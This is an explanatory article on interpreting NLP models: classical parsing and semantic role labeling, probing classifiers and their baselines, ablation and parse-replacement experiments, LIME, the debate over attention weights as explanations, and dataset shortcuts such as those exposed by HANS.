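# Interpreting language-processing models: what parsers, semantic role labelers and classifiers reveal about learned representations

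## What are parsers, role labelers and probes?

A parser is a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, such as which noun is the subject of a verb or which words form a phrase. A semantic role labeler works out who did what to whom. For decades, both were standard tools in natural language processing, and programs for translation or question answering used their output. Language models such as GPT and Llama translate and answer questions without either. They represent words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers with no grammatical labels. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those vectors to find out whether the grammar can be recovered from them.

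The older programs have become less central to the field, as the contents page of a widely used textbook shows. The August 2026 release of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) puts tagging, parsing, role labeling and coreference in a third volume, after two volumes on language models and their tools. The second volume has a new chapter on interpretability, which is about half written.

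### The classical pipeline

Older language-processing systems typically used a classical pipeline, a series of separate programs that each worked on the output of the one before. Given the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are rusty," a tagger first labels each word with its part of speech. A dependency parser then links each word to the word it depends on, called its head, and names the relation between them.

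| Word | Part of speech | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | determiner | keys | det (determiner) |
| keys | noun | rusty | nsubj (subject) |
| to | preposition | cabinet | case (case marker) |
| the | determiner | cabinet | det (determiner) |
| cabinet | noun | keys | nmod (noun modifier) |
| are | auxiliary verb | rusty | cop (copula) |
| rusty | adjective | none | root |

The relation names come from Universal Dependencies, an open project that defines 37 relations and has nearly 200 annotated collections of sentences, called treebanks, in more than 100 languages. *Dependency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives three conditions for such a set of links to be a tree: one word is the root and has no head, every other word has exactly one head, and a single path leads from the root to each word. Some of the analysis is convention and varies between schemes, so a probe trained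 on one scheme's trees tests for that scheme. For example, Universal Dependencies makes "rusty" the root and attaches "are" to it, while other schemes make the verb the root.

A constituency parse describes the same sentence by grouping words into nested phrases: [[The keys] [to [the cabinet]]] [are rusty]. It has a node for every phrase, so "the keys to the cabinet" is a unit with its own label. A dependency parse has only words and links between them, including direct links from a verb to its subject and object. It works better for languages such as Czech, where a phrase-structure grammar would need a separate rule for each place an adverbial phrase can appear.

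This literature often uses the sentence about the keys because "are" agrees with "keys," while the nearest noun, "cabinet," is singular. A program that matched the verb to the nearest noun would write "is." To get the verb right every time, a program needs something like the tree.

Two more steps of the pipeline deal with reference. If the next sentence were "They came from Ohio," named entity recognition would mark "Ohio" as a place, and coreference resolution would link "they" to the keys.

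Semantic role labeling identifies events and the roles their participants play. In "The dog bit the child," the predicate is "bit," the dog is the agent (the one who acts) and the child is the patient (the one acted on). Unlike parsing, role labeling treats "The child was bitten by the dog" the same way, even though the child is now the grammatical subject. Jurafsky and Martin (2015), in *Semantic Role Labeling*, give the example of a company buying stock, which a text may report with the verb "bought," the verb "sold" or the noun "purchase"; a role labeler should find the same buyer each time. Labelers also mark circumstances such as location. In a lecture example from Iyyer (2018), in *semantic role labeling*, a police officer detains a suspect "at the scene of the crime," and the labeler marks that phrase as the location.

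### Vectors, layers and hidden states

A neural network trained to translate or predict text works on vectors throughout, with no built-in tagger and no parse tree as an intermediate output. Early systems such as Word2Vec (2013) gave each word one fixed vector, which a small network learned by predicting words from their neighbors. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, recounts the best-known result, that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point whose nearest word vector is "queen." But "bank" has the same fixed vector whether it means the side of a river or a lender, and averaging the vectors of the words in a sentence loses their order.

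Modern language models recompute each vector in context. Nearly all of them are transformers, a network design from 2017. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; GPT-3 breaks "linguistics" into "ling," "u" and "istics." Each token starts with a fixed vector and then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention computes a weighted mix of other tokens' vectors for each token, and the layer uses this mix to update the token's own vector. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. GPT-3 has 96 layers. The smaller version of BERT, a model Google released in 2018, has twelve layers and hidden states of 768 numbers each, so a seven-token sentence yields 84 hidden states.

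BERT learned to fill in words removed from a text by using the words on both sides, so each of its hidden states can reflect the whole sentence. GPT and Llama models learn to predict the next token, and each of their hidden states depends only on the token at its position and the tokens before it.

The vector for "keys" can reflect its head, "rusty," in BERT but not in GPT, where it depends only on "keys" and the words before it. A probe that looks for this link in GPT therefore also needs the vector for "rusty." But GPT predicts the word after "cabinet" from the hidden states at "cabinet," so those states must carry the information that "keys" is plural if the model is to give "are" a higher probability than "is." To compare the two kinds of model fairly, researchers have to report which vectors they gave the probe.

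### What a probe is, formally

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, sets out the framework that most of this work fits into. Let $f$ be the original model, which maps an input $x$ to an output $\hat{y}$, and let $f_l(x)$ be what it computes for $x$ at layer $l$. A probe is a second function,

$$g: f_l(x) \mapsto \hat{z},$$

which predicts a property $z$, such as a part of speech, from those hidden states. Researchers train $g$ on a probing dataset $\mathcal{D}_P$ of inputs with known values of $z$. They keep $f$ frozen, which means that none of its weights change. Then they report a performance, which Belinkov writes as $\text{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P)$, where $\mathcal{D}_O$ is the data on which $f$ learned its original task. The notation is clumsy but it has a point. The score depends on four things, and people tend to quote it as if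 it were a fact about $f$ alone.

The simplest probe is linear and computes $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$ from a hidden state $h$. $W$ holds one row of weights for each possible label, $b$ holds one extra number for each, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to raise the probability of the right label. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, note that this is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a merely local optimum. With the 17 part-of-speech tags of Universal Dependencies and BERT's 768-number vectors, the probe has 13,073 adjustable numbers, against roughly 110 million in BERT itself. Some researchers instead use a small network with its own hidden layer, which can pick up patterns that a linear probe misses. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on detecting security flaws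 in code, describes training a separate probe after each layer as the usual practice with large language models.

The word "classifier" can be confusing here because both $f$ and $g$ can be classifiers. In Belinkov's example, $f$ is a sentiment model, which sorts texts by the opinion they express, and $g$ predicts parts of speech from the sentiment model's hidden states. Explaining why the sentiment model gave a particular text its label is a different task from probing. A University of Amsterdam course, *NLP1 Intro to Interpretability 2025* (2025), illustrates this task with a film review, "The year's best and most unpredictable comedy," which a model labels positive. The explanation highlights the words that contributed most to the label. The unambiguous terms are "text classifier" for a model that sorts texts and "probe" for a classifier trained on another model's hidden states.

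### One run from start to finish

In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) tested, among other things, whether a sentence's vector shows if the subject of its main clause is singular or plural. They took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books and used an automatic parser to label each subject as singular or plural. They used 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for tuning and 10,000 for testing, with equal numbers of singular and plural subjects. No subject noun in the test set occurred as a subject in the training set, so a probe could not succeed by memorizing that "keys" is plural.

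They then ran the sentences through several frozen models. One was an LSTM, a type of network from before the transformer that processes a sentence word by word, here in both directions. It had been trained to translate English into French. To get a single vector per sentence, they took the highest value for each position in the vector across the hidden states of all the words. They then trained a small neural network to predict the label from these vectors. Its accuracy, the share of test sentences it labeled correctly, was 90.3%.

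Whether that is a lot depends on the comparison.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the same answer every time | 50.0 |
| Weighted counts of the sentence's words | 68.9 |
| Average of fixed word vectors | 82.1 |
| Vectors from the same LSTM, never trained | 85.8 |
| Vectors from the LSTM trained to translate | 90.3 |

An average of word vectors doesn't identify which noun is the subject, but a classifier using it still predicts the subject's number with 82.1% accuracy. This is because the subject's number is also the most common number among the nouns in 75.9% of the test sentences. The untrained LSTM has random weights, though it starts from ready-made word vectors, and a classifier using its sentence vectors reaches 85.8%. Learning to translate therefore added 4.5 points, whereas comparing the trained model only with the 50% baseline would suggest a gain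 of 40.

Errors in the parser's labels also limit what a probe's score can show. One of the paper's authors checked 200 test sentences by hand and found the parser's label right in 88% of them, so a probe that agrees with the labels 90.3% of the time is at that limit. Another LSTM, trained to produce the same parser's trees, reached 95.1%, and Conneau and colleagues attribute such scores to the model having learned the parser's mistakes.

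Baselines are still a concern. BlackboxNLP (2026), an annual workshop on interpreting language-processing networks, asks participants in its 2026 reproducibility challenge to re-examine the baselines of published results, including random and trivial ones.

### Scores for roles and trees

Accuracy flatters a system when one answer dominates. Most phrases in a text play no role in any given event, so a role labeler that always answered "no role" would be right most of the time. Researchers therefore use F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the labels a system assigned that are correct. Recall is the share of the true labels that it found. F1 is their harmonic mean,

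$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Suppose a text has 16 agents, and a labeler marks 10 phrases as agents, 8 of them correctly. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5, and F1, their harmonic mean, is about 0.62. F1 is closer to the lower of the two, so a labeler can't get a high F1 just by marking only the phrases it is most confident about or by marking as many as possible.

The usual measure for trees is the share of words that get the right head, called the unlabeled attachment score (UAS). The labeled attachment score (LAS) counts only words that get both the right head and the right relation. Jurafsky and Martin give a parse of "Book me the flight through Houston" in which five of the six words have the right head but only four also have the right relation, so the UAS is 5/6 and the LAS is 2/3.

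Probing work often uses a more lenient measure, the undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS). This is the share of links in the true tree that also appear in the predicted tree, regardless of which word in each link is the head. "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" has six links. A predicted tree that attaches "are" to "cabinet" instead of "rusty" but gets everything else right scores 5/6. Treating "keys" as the head of "rusty" would not lower the score. A baseline that links every word to the next one finds three of the six links (the–keys, the–cabinet, are–rusty) and scores 50% without using any grammar.

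### Where the method came from

Belinkov traces probing to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. In 2016 Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight did the same with the hidden states of a translation network, to find out how much syntax it had learned without having it built in. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested whether sentence vectors encoded sentence length, word content and word order. They were surprised that classifiers could predict length from averaged word vectors with 45% to 65% accuracy, against a baseline of 20%. This was possible largely because averaging more words tends to produce a vector with a smaller norm. Alain and Bengio, who worked on image recognition, called their linear classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a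 network. In 2018 Conneau and colleagues introduced ten probing tasks, from sentence length to the depth of the parse tree, and made the data public. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from July 2026, still counts probing among the core approaches.

### Two doubts

**Did the probe learn the task itself?** The words of a sentence already contain all the information a parser needs to build the tree. By the data processing inequality, nothing a network computes from those words can add information about the tree. Alain and Bengio discussed this theorem because their results seemed at first to contradict it. In ResNet-50, an image network, the error of their probes fell from 94% near the input to 31% near the output, although no later layer can hold more information about the image than an earlier one. They explained that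 a probe measures how conveniently the information is arranged. That interpretation is sensible for a linear probe, but a powerful probe with plenty of labeled data can learn to rearrange the information itself, which makes it a parser that takes hidden states as input. One way to check for this is a control task, in which the labels are arbitrary and a probe can succeed only by memorizing them.

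Low scores are also hard to interpret. Adi and colleagues assumed that if no classifier can predict a property from a vector, the vector does not encode that property, or not in a useful way. Conneau and colleagues later tested an LSTM trained to reproduce its input sentence, using a probe to predict which of 1,000 words the sentence contained. The probe scored 17.5%, compared with 88.8% on the untrained version of the same network. Reproducing a sentence requires information about its words, so the trained network probably stored that information in a form the probe could not extract.

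A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, which Belinkov calls a main limitation of the method. Researchers train the probe $g$ after the model $f$, and scoring $g$ doesn't involve the task $f$ was built for. A hidden state might encode that "keys" is plural only as a by-product, with no effect on the next word the model predicts. The 2018 results already gave some reason to worry about this. LSTMs trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another produced the best vectors for practical tasks such as sentiment classification, but they scored 80.7% on subject number, below the untrained network.

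A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from the model's hidden states. The model uses the property if removing or altering it changes the output in the way we would expect from that property. A property can be decodable without being used, and probe accuracy is evidence only that it is decodable. Evidence of use requires an intervention, which is a change to the hidden states while the model runs.

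## How were parsers, role labelers and text classifiers explained before transformers?

In the classical pipeline, the parser wrote out a parse tree and the role labeler took it as input, so researchers could read the tree without a probe. They could also hide parts of it from the labeler, or replace it with a correct one, and measure how the labels changed. This was mostly not possible with the neural parsers and labelers of the 2010s, so researchers had to find other ways to learn what these systems relied on.

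### A role labeler with named features

In *Automatic Labeling of Semantic Roles*, Gildea and Jurafsky (2002) trained a labeler on about 37,000 sentences from FrameNet, a project whose annotators mark semantic roles by hand. FrameNet defines roles for each type of situation. In "She blames the Government for failing to do enough to help," "She" is the Judge, "the Government" is the Evaluee and "for failing to do enough to help" is the Reason. An automatic parser built a constituency tree for each sentence, and the labeler described each phrase with a few features.

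| Feature | What it records |
|---|---|
| Phrase type | Whether the phrase is a noun phrase, a prepositional phrase, a clause and so on |
| Path | The route through the tree from the predicate to the phrase |
| Governing category | Whether a noun phrase sits under a sentence node (usually a subject) or a verb phrase node (usually an object) |
| Position | Whether the phrase comes before or after the predicate |
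| Voice | Whether the verb is active or passive |
| Head word | The main word of the phrase |

In "He ate some pancakes," the parse-tree path from "ate" to "He" is VB↑VP↑S↓NP, which goes up from the verb through the verb phrase to the sentence, then down to the noun phrase. The path to "some pancakes" is VB↑VP↓NP. Voice matters because the subject of a passive verb often has the same role as the object of an active one. Head words help because a phrase headed by "brother" is more likely to be a Speaker than one headed by "proposal," which is more likely to be a Topic.

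The labeler turned these features into probabilities by counting. With $r$ for the role, $pt$ for the phrase type, $gov$ for the governing category and $t$ for the predicate, one of its estimates was

$$P(r \mid pt, gov, t) = \frac{\#(r, pt, gov, t)}{\#(pt, gov, t)}.$$

For the verb "abduct," the training data had 13 noun phrases in subject position, of which 6 were Agents and 7 were Themes (the people abducted). All 9 noun phrases in object position were Themes. Anyone who doubted a label could look up these counts. The counts also show a weakness of this estimate, which leaves out voice and so cannot distinguish "the gang abducted him" from "he was abducted."

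Most full combinations of features never occurred in training, so Gildea and Jurafsky combined eight estimates that each used a few features. The estimate based on head word, phrase type and predicate was right 87.4% of the time when that combination had appeared in training, which was true for only half of the test phrases. For the rest, the system used less specific estimates. Given the phrase boundaries, it labeled 80.4% of phrases correctly on development data, compared with 40.9% for always choosing the predicate's most common role.

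They then tested three features that all help to tell subjects from objects, using one at a time in an otherwise identical system.

| Feature for telling subjects from objects | Accuracy without voice (%) | Accuracy with voice tied to the feature (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 76.0 |
| Path | 79.4 | 80.4 |
| Governing category | 79.1 | 80.7 |
| Position | 79.9 | 80.5 |

Differences of less than one point are not statistically significant here. The system needed some way to tell subjects from objects, and knowing whether a phrase came before or after the verb worked as well as using the parse tree. An ablation, which removes part of a system, measures only what the remaining parts cannot replace. Removing the path feature from a system that also had position would therefore have barely lowered the score, and a researcher might have concluded that grammatical function was unimportant.

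The tree mattered more when the system also had to find the phrases, a harder task on which it reached 65% precision and 61% recall. In 13% of cases, the tree had no phrase that matched the one the annotators had marked, mostly because of parser errors. In a test sentence about a horse race, "the result was announced: Mandarin by a head," the message is "Mandarin by a head," but the parser split it into two phrases, so the labeler marked two roles instead of one. The researchers could trace this mistake to the parser because they could inspect the tree.

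### Giving the labeler a correct parse

Punyakanok, Roth and Yih (2008), in *The Importance of Syntactic Parsing and Inference in Semantic Role Labeling*, measured how much such errors hurt role labeling. Their labeler worked in four stages. It first pruned the tree to a list of candidate phrases by moving up from the verb to the root and collecting the neighbors at each level. A classifier then decided which candidates were arguments, meaning phrases that play a role, and another assigned the roles. The last stage enforced rules, such as that two arguments of a verb cannot overlap.

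They trained some versions on full parse trees and others on only shallow parses, which mark clauses and short, unnested phrases. They ran each version with correct parses from a treebank and with the output of automatic parsers. A third condition used automatic parses but took the list of candidates from the correct trees.

| Parses used | F1 with full trees | F1 with shallow parses |
|---|---|---|
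| Correct throughout | 86.81 | 75.31 |
| Automatic throughout | 76.29 | 71.06 |
| Automatic, with candidates from correct trees | 84.63 | 85.08 |

Replacing the automatic trees with correct ones raised F1 by 10.5 points. Correcting only the list of candidates accounted for 8.3 of those points. With the corrected list, the shallow version did as well as the one with full trees. So the tree was useful mainly for identifying which strings of words formed phrases, and much less for determining each phrase's role.

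The correct trees may have had an unfair advantage. The annotators of PropBank, the role-labeled corpus in this experiment, added roles to phrases that the treebank had already marked. As a result, 98.7% of the arguments in the test set match a phrase in the correct trees, and 93.8% match one in the automatic trees. A correct tree therefore gives the labeler part of the answer as well as more accurate syntax.

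The experiment also showed that improving the score of one stage can make the complete system worse. For the shallow version, Punyakanok and colleagues replaced the pruning rules with classifiers that predicted where arguments start and end. The classifiers chose candidates with a higher F1 than the pruning rules did (39.17 against 36.04 with automatic parses), but the complete system did worse. They had removed the easy candidates and left many that overlapped and differed by only a word or two, which were hard for the next stage to separate.

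### Labeling without a parser

One way to keep parser errors from harming a role labeler is to drop the parser. In *A Simple and Accurate Syntax-Agnostic Neural Model for Dependency-based Semantic Role Labeling*, Marcheggiani, Frolov and Titov (2017) predicted roles without a parse, using the hidden states of a BiLSTM, a pair of LSTMs that process the sentence in opposite directions. Their model was competitive on English, Chinese, Czech and Spanish, and it had the best reported results on standard tests with text from outside the training domain, where parsers are unreliable. *A Full End-to-End Semantic Role Labeler, Syntax-agnostic Over Syntax-aware?* (2018) reported a parser-free model that outperformed the best labeler with a parser on English and Chinese.

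These results show that a labeler can do without a parser's output, but not whether the network works out the syntax for itself. Because there was no tree to inspect, He, Lee and colleagues (2017) studied the mistakes in the final labels in *Deep Semantic Role Labeling*. They built an eight-layer BiLSTM labeler that marked each word as the beginning of an argument, inside one or outside one. An ensemble of five such models reached an F1 of 84.6 on newspaper text, against 79.4 for Punyakanok and colleagues' competition system.

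He et al. then corrected the labeler's output one type of error at a time and recorded how much of the total error each correction removed. Correcting the roles of phrases whose boundaries were already right removed 29.3%, correcting boundaries removed 18.0%, and splitting or merging phrases removed another 25.3%. Of the phrases involved in splitting or merging, 62% were prepositional. For example, in "Sumitomo financed the acquisition from Sears," the model treated "from Sears" as an argument of "financed," although it belongs to "acquisition." The neural labeler still had this classic parsing problem, but it missed far fewer arguments than the older systems, perhaps because parser errors could not make it miss a phrase.

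Error analysis of this kind describes what a network gets wrong but does not locate the cause inside it. He et al. also penalized arguments that did not match a phrase in a given parse. They found that correct parses could improve the labeler significantly, so the network had evidently not extracted all the useful syntax from the words. Existing parsers, however, made too many errors for their parses to be used effectively.

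Emma Strubell and colleagues (2018), in *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling*, put syntax back into a neural labeler. Their model used self-attention, the mechanism found in transformers, which runs several sets of attention weights, called heads, in parallel. They trained one head to attend to each word's syntactic parent, so its weights in effect formed a dependency tree. At test time, they could overwrite these weights with a tree from a better parser without retraining the model. This revived the earlier experiment of replacing the parse, but it was possible only because they had decided in advance where the model would represent the parse. The model beat the previous best comparable labeler by 2.5 F1 points on newspaper text and by more than 3.5 on text from other domains.

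### What neural parsers learned for themselves

Older dependency parsers scored a possible link using features of the partly built tree, such as the other words already attached to the same head. *Simple and Accurate Dependency Parsing Using Bidirectional LSTM Feature Representations* (Kiperwasser and Goldberg, 2016) replaced most of these features with the BiLSTM vectors of a few words. One of the paper's parsers reached an unlabeled attachment score of 93.6 on English with four such vectors and 93.9 with eleven.

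Falenska and Kuhn (2019), in *The (Non-)Utility of Structural Features in BiLSTM-based Dependency Parsers*, asked why these parsers need so few structural features. They trained parsers with and without a BiLSTM, and with and without features of the tree, on treebanks in nine languages. In a parser that scores whole trees, adding information about siblings (words that share a head) raised the labeled attachment score by 0.81 points without a BiLSTM. With a BiLSTM, the gain was 0.07 points, which was not significant. In a parser that builds the tree step by step, adding tree features to a model with a BiLSTM significantly lowered accuracy on seven of ten treebanks.

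To see whether the BiLSTM was supplying the same information, they measured how sensitive each word's vector $v$ was to the input vector $x_i$ of every word in the sentence:

$$\text{impact}(v, i) = 100 \times \frac{\lVert \partial v / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert \partial v / \partial x_j \rVert}.$$

The numerator measures how much $v$ changes when $x_i$ changes slightly, and the denominator scales the impacts so that they add up to 100 across all the words. In the step-by-step parser, a word five positions away had an average impact below 2.5%, but a word's head at that distance had an impact of around 5%. The vectors were more sensitive to grammatically related words than to unrelated ones equally far away.

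Falenska and Kuhn also retrained the parsers with a related word hidden from the BiLSTM. For the parser that scores whole trees, accuracy fell most when they hid a sibling. This is better evidence of reliance than the redundancy of the features alone. But, as they point out, hiding a word changes the distances between the other words. It also removes the word's meaning along with its place in the tree. The retrained parser is also a different model and may have learned to compensate, so the test is weaker than an intervention on the original parser.

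Gaddy, Stern and Klein (2018), in *What's Going On in Neural Constituency Parsers?*, studied a parser that, unlike classical constituency parsers, had no grammar rules about which phrases can appear inside which others. It scored every possible phrase separately, yet reached an F1 of 92.08 on a standard test. To probe it, they froze its BiLSTM and trained a small network to predict, from a phrase's vector, the label of the phrase containing it. The network was right 92.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% for guessing from the phrase's own label.

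The label of the containing phrase is therefore decodable. But the probe had a hidden layer, and the comparison did not include an untrained BiLSTM, so some of the 92.3% may come from what the probe itself learned. A second experiment gives stronger evidence on whether the parser needs a grammar. Gaddy and colleagues trained a version that did not require its phrases to form a tree. It scored 92.20 on development data, against 92.22 for the original, and 94.5% of its outputs were still valid trees.

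A probe also recovered each of 25 hand-written word features, such as whether a word ends in "-ing" or contains a digit, with at least 99.7% accuracy from the part of the parser that processes spelling. Some of those scores are weak evidence because few words have the feature. For example, always answering that a word does not end in "-est" is right 99.63% of the time. But always giving the most common answer to whether a word is all lowercase is right only 57% of the time, and the probe reached 99.95%.

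### When the form of the information matters

*What Do Recurrent Neural Network Grammars Learn About Syntax?* (Kuncoro, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2016) studied a network that generates a sentence and its constituency tree together. At each step, the network opens a phrase, produces a word or closes a phrase. When it closes a phrase, it combines the vectors of the phrase's parts into a single vector. It keeps a stack of finished and unfinished phrases, a list of the words so far, and a history of its actions. Only the stack contains the combined vectors.

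The researchers trained versions of the model without some of these records and tested them on parsing and on predicting text. They measured text prediction by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Version | Parsing F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All three records | 93.3 | 105.2 |
| Without the history | 93.2 | 105.7 |
| Without the word list | 93.3 | 106.1 |
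| Without the stack | 92.5 | 113.1 |
| Stack only | 93.6 | 101.2 |

Each version had enough information to reconstruct the partial tree, so the differences come mostly from the form of that information. Even with the full grammatical structure in its input, the network without the stack predicted text barely better than an ordinary LSTM with no trees, which had a perplexity of 113.4.

To see what went into a phrase's vector, Kuncoro and colleagues added attention weights, which measure how much each part contributes and add up to one. They compared the most heavily weighted part with the phrase's head under linguists' rules. In "the final hour," the noun got a weight of 0.81 and "the" got zero, which fits the rules. But in a verb phrase made of "handle" and a noun phrase, the noun phrase got 0.91 and the verb only 0.09, although every standard set of rules makes the verb the head. Kuncoro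 and colleagues describe the weights as largely agreeing with the rules, but when they converted the weights into dependency trees, only 49.8% of words had the head given by one set of rules, and 40.4% the head given by another. About 90% of verbs got a different head. Against the first set of rules, so did 30% of determiners and 6% of particles, such as the "up" in "make something up."

The network found phrases almost as well when it was trained without their labels. A version with attention, trained on trees that had brackets but no labels such as "noun phrase," scored 93.5 on finding the right brackets, compared with 94.2 with labels. Its phrase vectors still formed clusters that largely matched the missing categories.

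### Explaining one decision of a text classifier

Users of a text classifier usually want to know why it gave a particular text its label. With a linear classifier, they can read the answer from its weights. Suppose a sentiment model has a weight of 1.5 for "best," −0.4 for "unpredictable" and 0.2 for "comedy." A review containing these three words scores 1.3, mostly because of "best," and the logistic function turns that score into a 79% probability that the review is positive. But weights can mislead when words occur together. If "Los" and "Angeles" always appear together, a model can give the whole weight to either word or split it between them without changing its predictions.

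For nonlinear classifiers, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* To approximate a classifier's behavior around one text, LIME deletes words from the text at random, runs the classifier on the shortened versions, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. It does not require access to the classifier's internals.

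Take the two-word review "not bad," and suppose a classifier gives these probabilities that the text is positive.

| Text | Classifier's probability | Importance in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.80 | 1 |
| not | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| bad | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| (empty) | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Let $z_{\text{not}}$ and $z_{\text{bad}}$ be 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is not. The linear model with the smallest weighted squared error is

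$$g(z) = 0.14 + 0.43\,z_{\text{not}} + 0.13\,z_{\text{bad}}.$$

LIME would give both words positive weights, with a larger weight for "not." This explains the review fairly well, since adding "bad" to "not" raises the probability of "positive" from 0.40 to 0.80, but it is a poor account of the classifier in general, which gives "bad" alone a probability of 0.10 where the linear model predicts 0.28. The weights also depend on the chosen importance values. If all four texts count equally, the weight of "not" becomes 0.30 and that of "bad" becomes zero. A sum of separate word effects cannot represent how "not" reverses "bad," the kind of relation a parse makes explicit.

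LIME is more useful for exposing a classifier that relies on the wrong words. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism that was about 94% accurate on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host," which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion.

### The dispute over attention weights

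By 2017 many text classifiers combined a BiLSTM with an attention layer. The layer gives each word's hidden state $h_i$ a weight $\alpha_i$, with the weights adding up to one, and passes the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i h_i$ to the final classifier. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map over the text and treated the highlighted words as the reasons for the decision.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued against treating attention weights as explanations. If the weights explain a decision, they reasoned, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different decision. They tested both predictions on sentiment classification, question answering and other tasks. For BiLSTM models, the weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving a word out. For many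 texts, Jain and Wallace could also find very different weights that left the output nearly unchanged. Exceptions included medical records in which a few terms almost settle a diagnosis of diabetes.

This can happen partly because a BiLSTM's hidden states mix information from the whole text. If the states at "film" and "dull" both carry the information that the film was dull, moving weight from one word to the other hardly changes the sum. A heat map shows which positions the classifier drew on, but the information at a position may have come from a different word.

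In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one text at a time, after training, without showing that any trained model would produce such weights. The attention layer and the rest of the network learn together, so weights inserted from outside are weak evidence of how the model works. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one wrong, unless an explanation has to be unique.

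Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed stricter tests of whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They first replaced the learned weights with equal ones, and on some datasets the classifier did about as well. Attention was unnecessary there, so those datasets were unsuitable for testing it as an explanation. On the others, they trained whole models to give the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible. They then gave each set of weights to a simpler classifier that processes words without context. The original weights helped it more than the altered ones, which suggests that they carry information about which words matter for the task.

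Wiegreffe and Pinter successfully counter the broad claim that attention weights explain nothing, but they do not show, or claim to show, that a heat map faithfully records how a classifier made a decision. To show that a classifier relied on a particular word, a researcher still has to change something and see whether the output changes. The same applies to the weights in Kuncoro and colleagues' grammar network, which describe how the network builds a phrase's vector but not which part of that vector later decisions depend on.

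### Shortcuts that explanations of single words can miss

A classifier can also be right for reasons that have little to do with its task. In natural language inference, a model gets two sentences and must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences for the largest datasets. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on those second sentences alone. It should have done no better than chance, about a third, but it correctly labeled 67% of the SNLI dataset and 53% of MultiNLI.

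The workers' word choices gave clues to the correct label. They often wrote contradictions by adding a negative word such as "nobody," and implied sentences by using a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog." When the researchers removed the test examples that their classifier could solve without the first sentence, the accuracy of inference models that read both sentences fell sharply. LIME could reveal a clue such as "nobody" because the clue is a single word.

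Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen (2019) found a different kind of shortcut in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models answered "implied" whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first, since this rule usually works on MultiNLI. They built a test set, HANS, with pairs for which the rule fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor," although every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, did far worse than chance on such pairs. This shortcut depends on the overlap between the sentences rather than on any particular word, so a method that assigns importance to words one by one has nothing useful to highlight.

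A role labeler would distinguish these two sentences because the doctor receives the money in one and pays it in the other. A language model's hidden states may well contain this distinction too, but BERT's failure on HANS shows that a classifier built on them can score well on an ordinary test without using the distinction.

### Three points of comparison with transformers

The older systems differ from transformers in what researchers can inspect, what they can replace and what they know about the later steps.

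| | Classical pipeline | BiLSTM parser or labeler | Transformer language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can researchers inspect intermediate results? | Yes, as tags and trees | Only indirectly, with probes or gradients | Only indirectly, with probes or similar methods |
| Can they replace them with correct ones? | Yes, with a parse from a treebank | Only if the design has a place for them | Not directly; they can alter hidden states |
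| Do they know that later steps use them? | Yes for the features a step takes as input; ablations show how much they matter | Partly, from ablations and retraining | Only after an intervention |

A transformer's hidden states and attention weights can be inspected, but they are numbers without grammatical labels, and finding semantic roles in them takes considerable effort. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small transformers on Wikipedia text, then tested whether a linear layer could answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" by marking the right words in a sentence. With the transformer layers frozen, F1 ranged from 36.4 for the smallest model to 44.7 for the largest, compared with 24.2 to 26.1 for untrained versions. Training the whole network on the task gave F1 scores of 44.6 to 65.8.

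Even this result should be interpreted cautiously, because the researchers let the vectors for individual tokens change while they trained the linear layer. When they trained probes on unchanged hidden states, with only 500 examples, F1 was between 10% and 26%. The amount of role information a transformer appears to contain depends heavily on the test. Gildea and Jurafsky could simply print the path and voice of each phrase, though they still needed experiments to find out how much each feature mattered.

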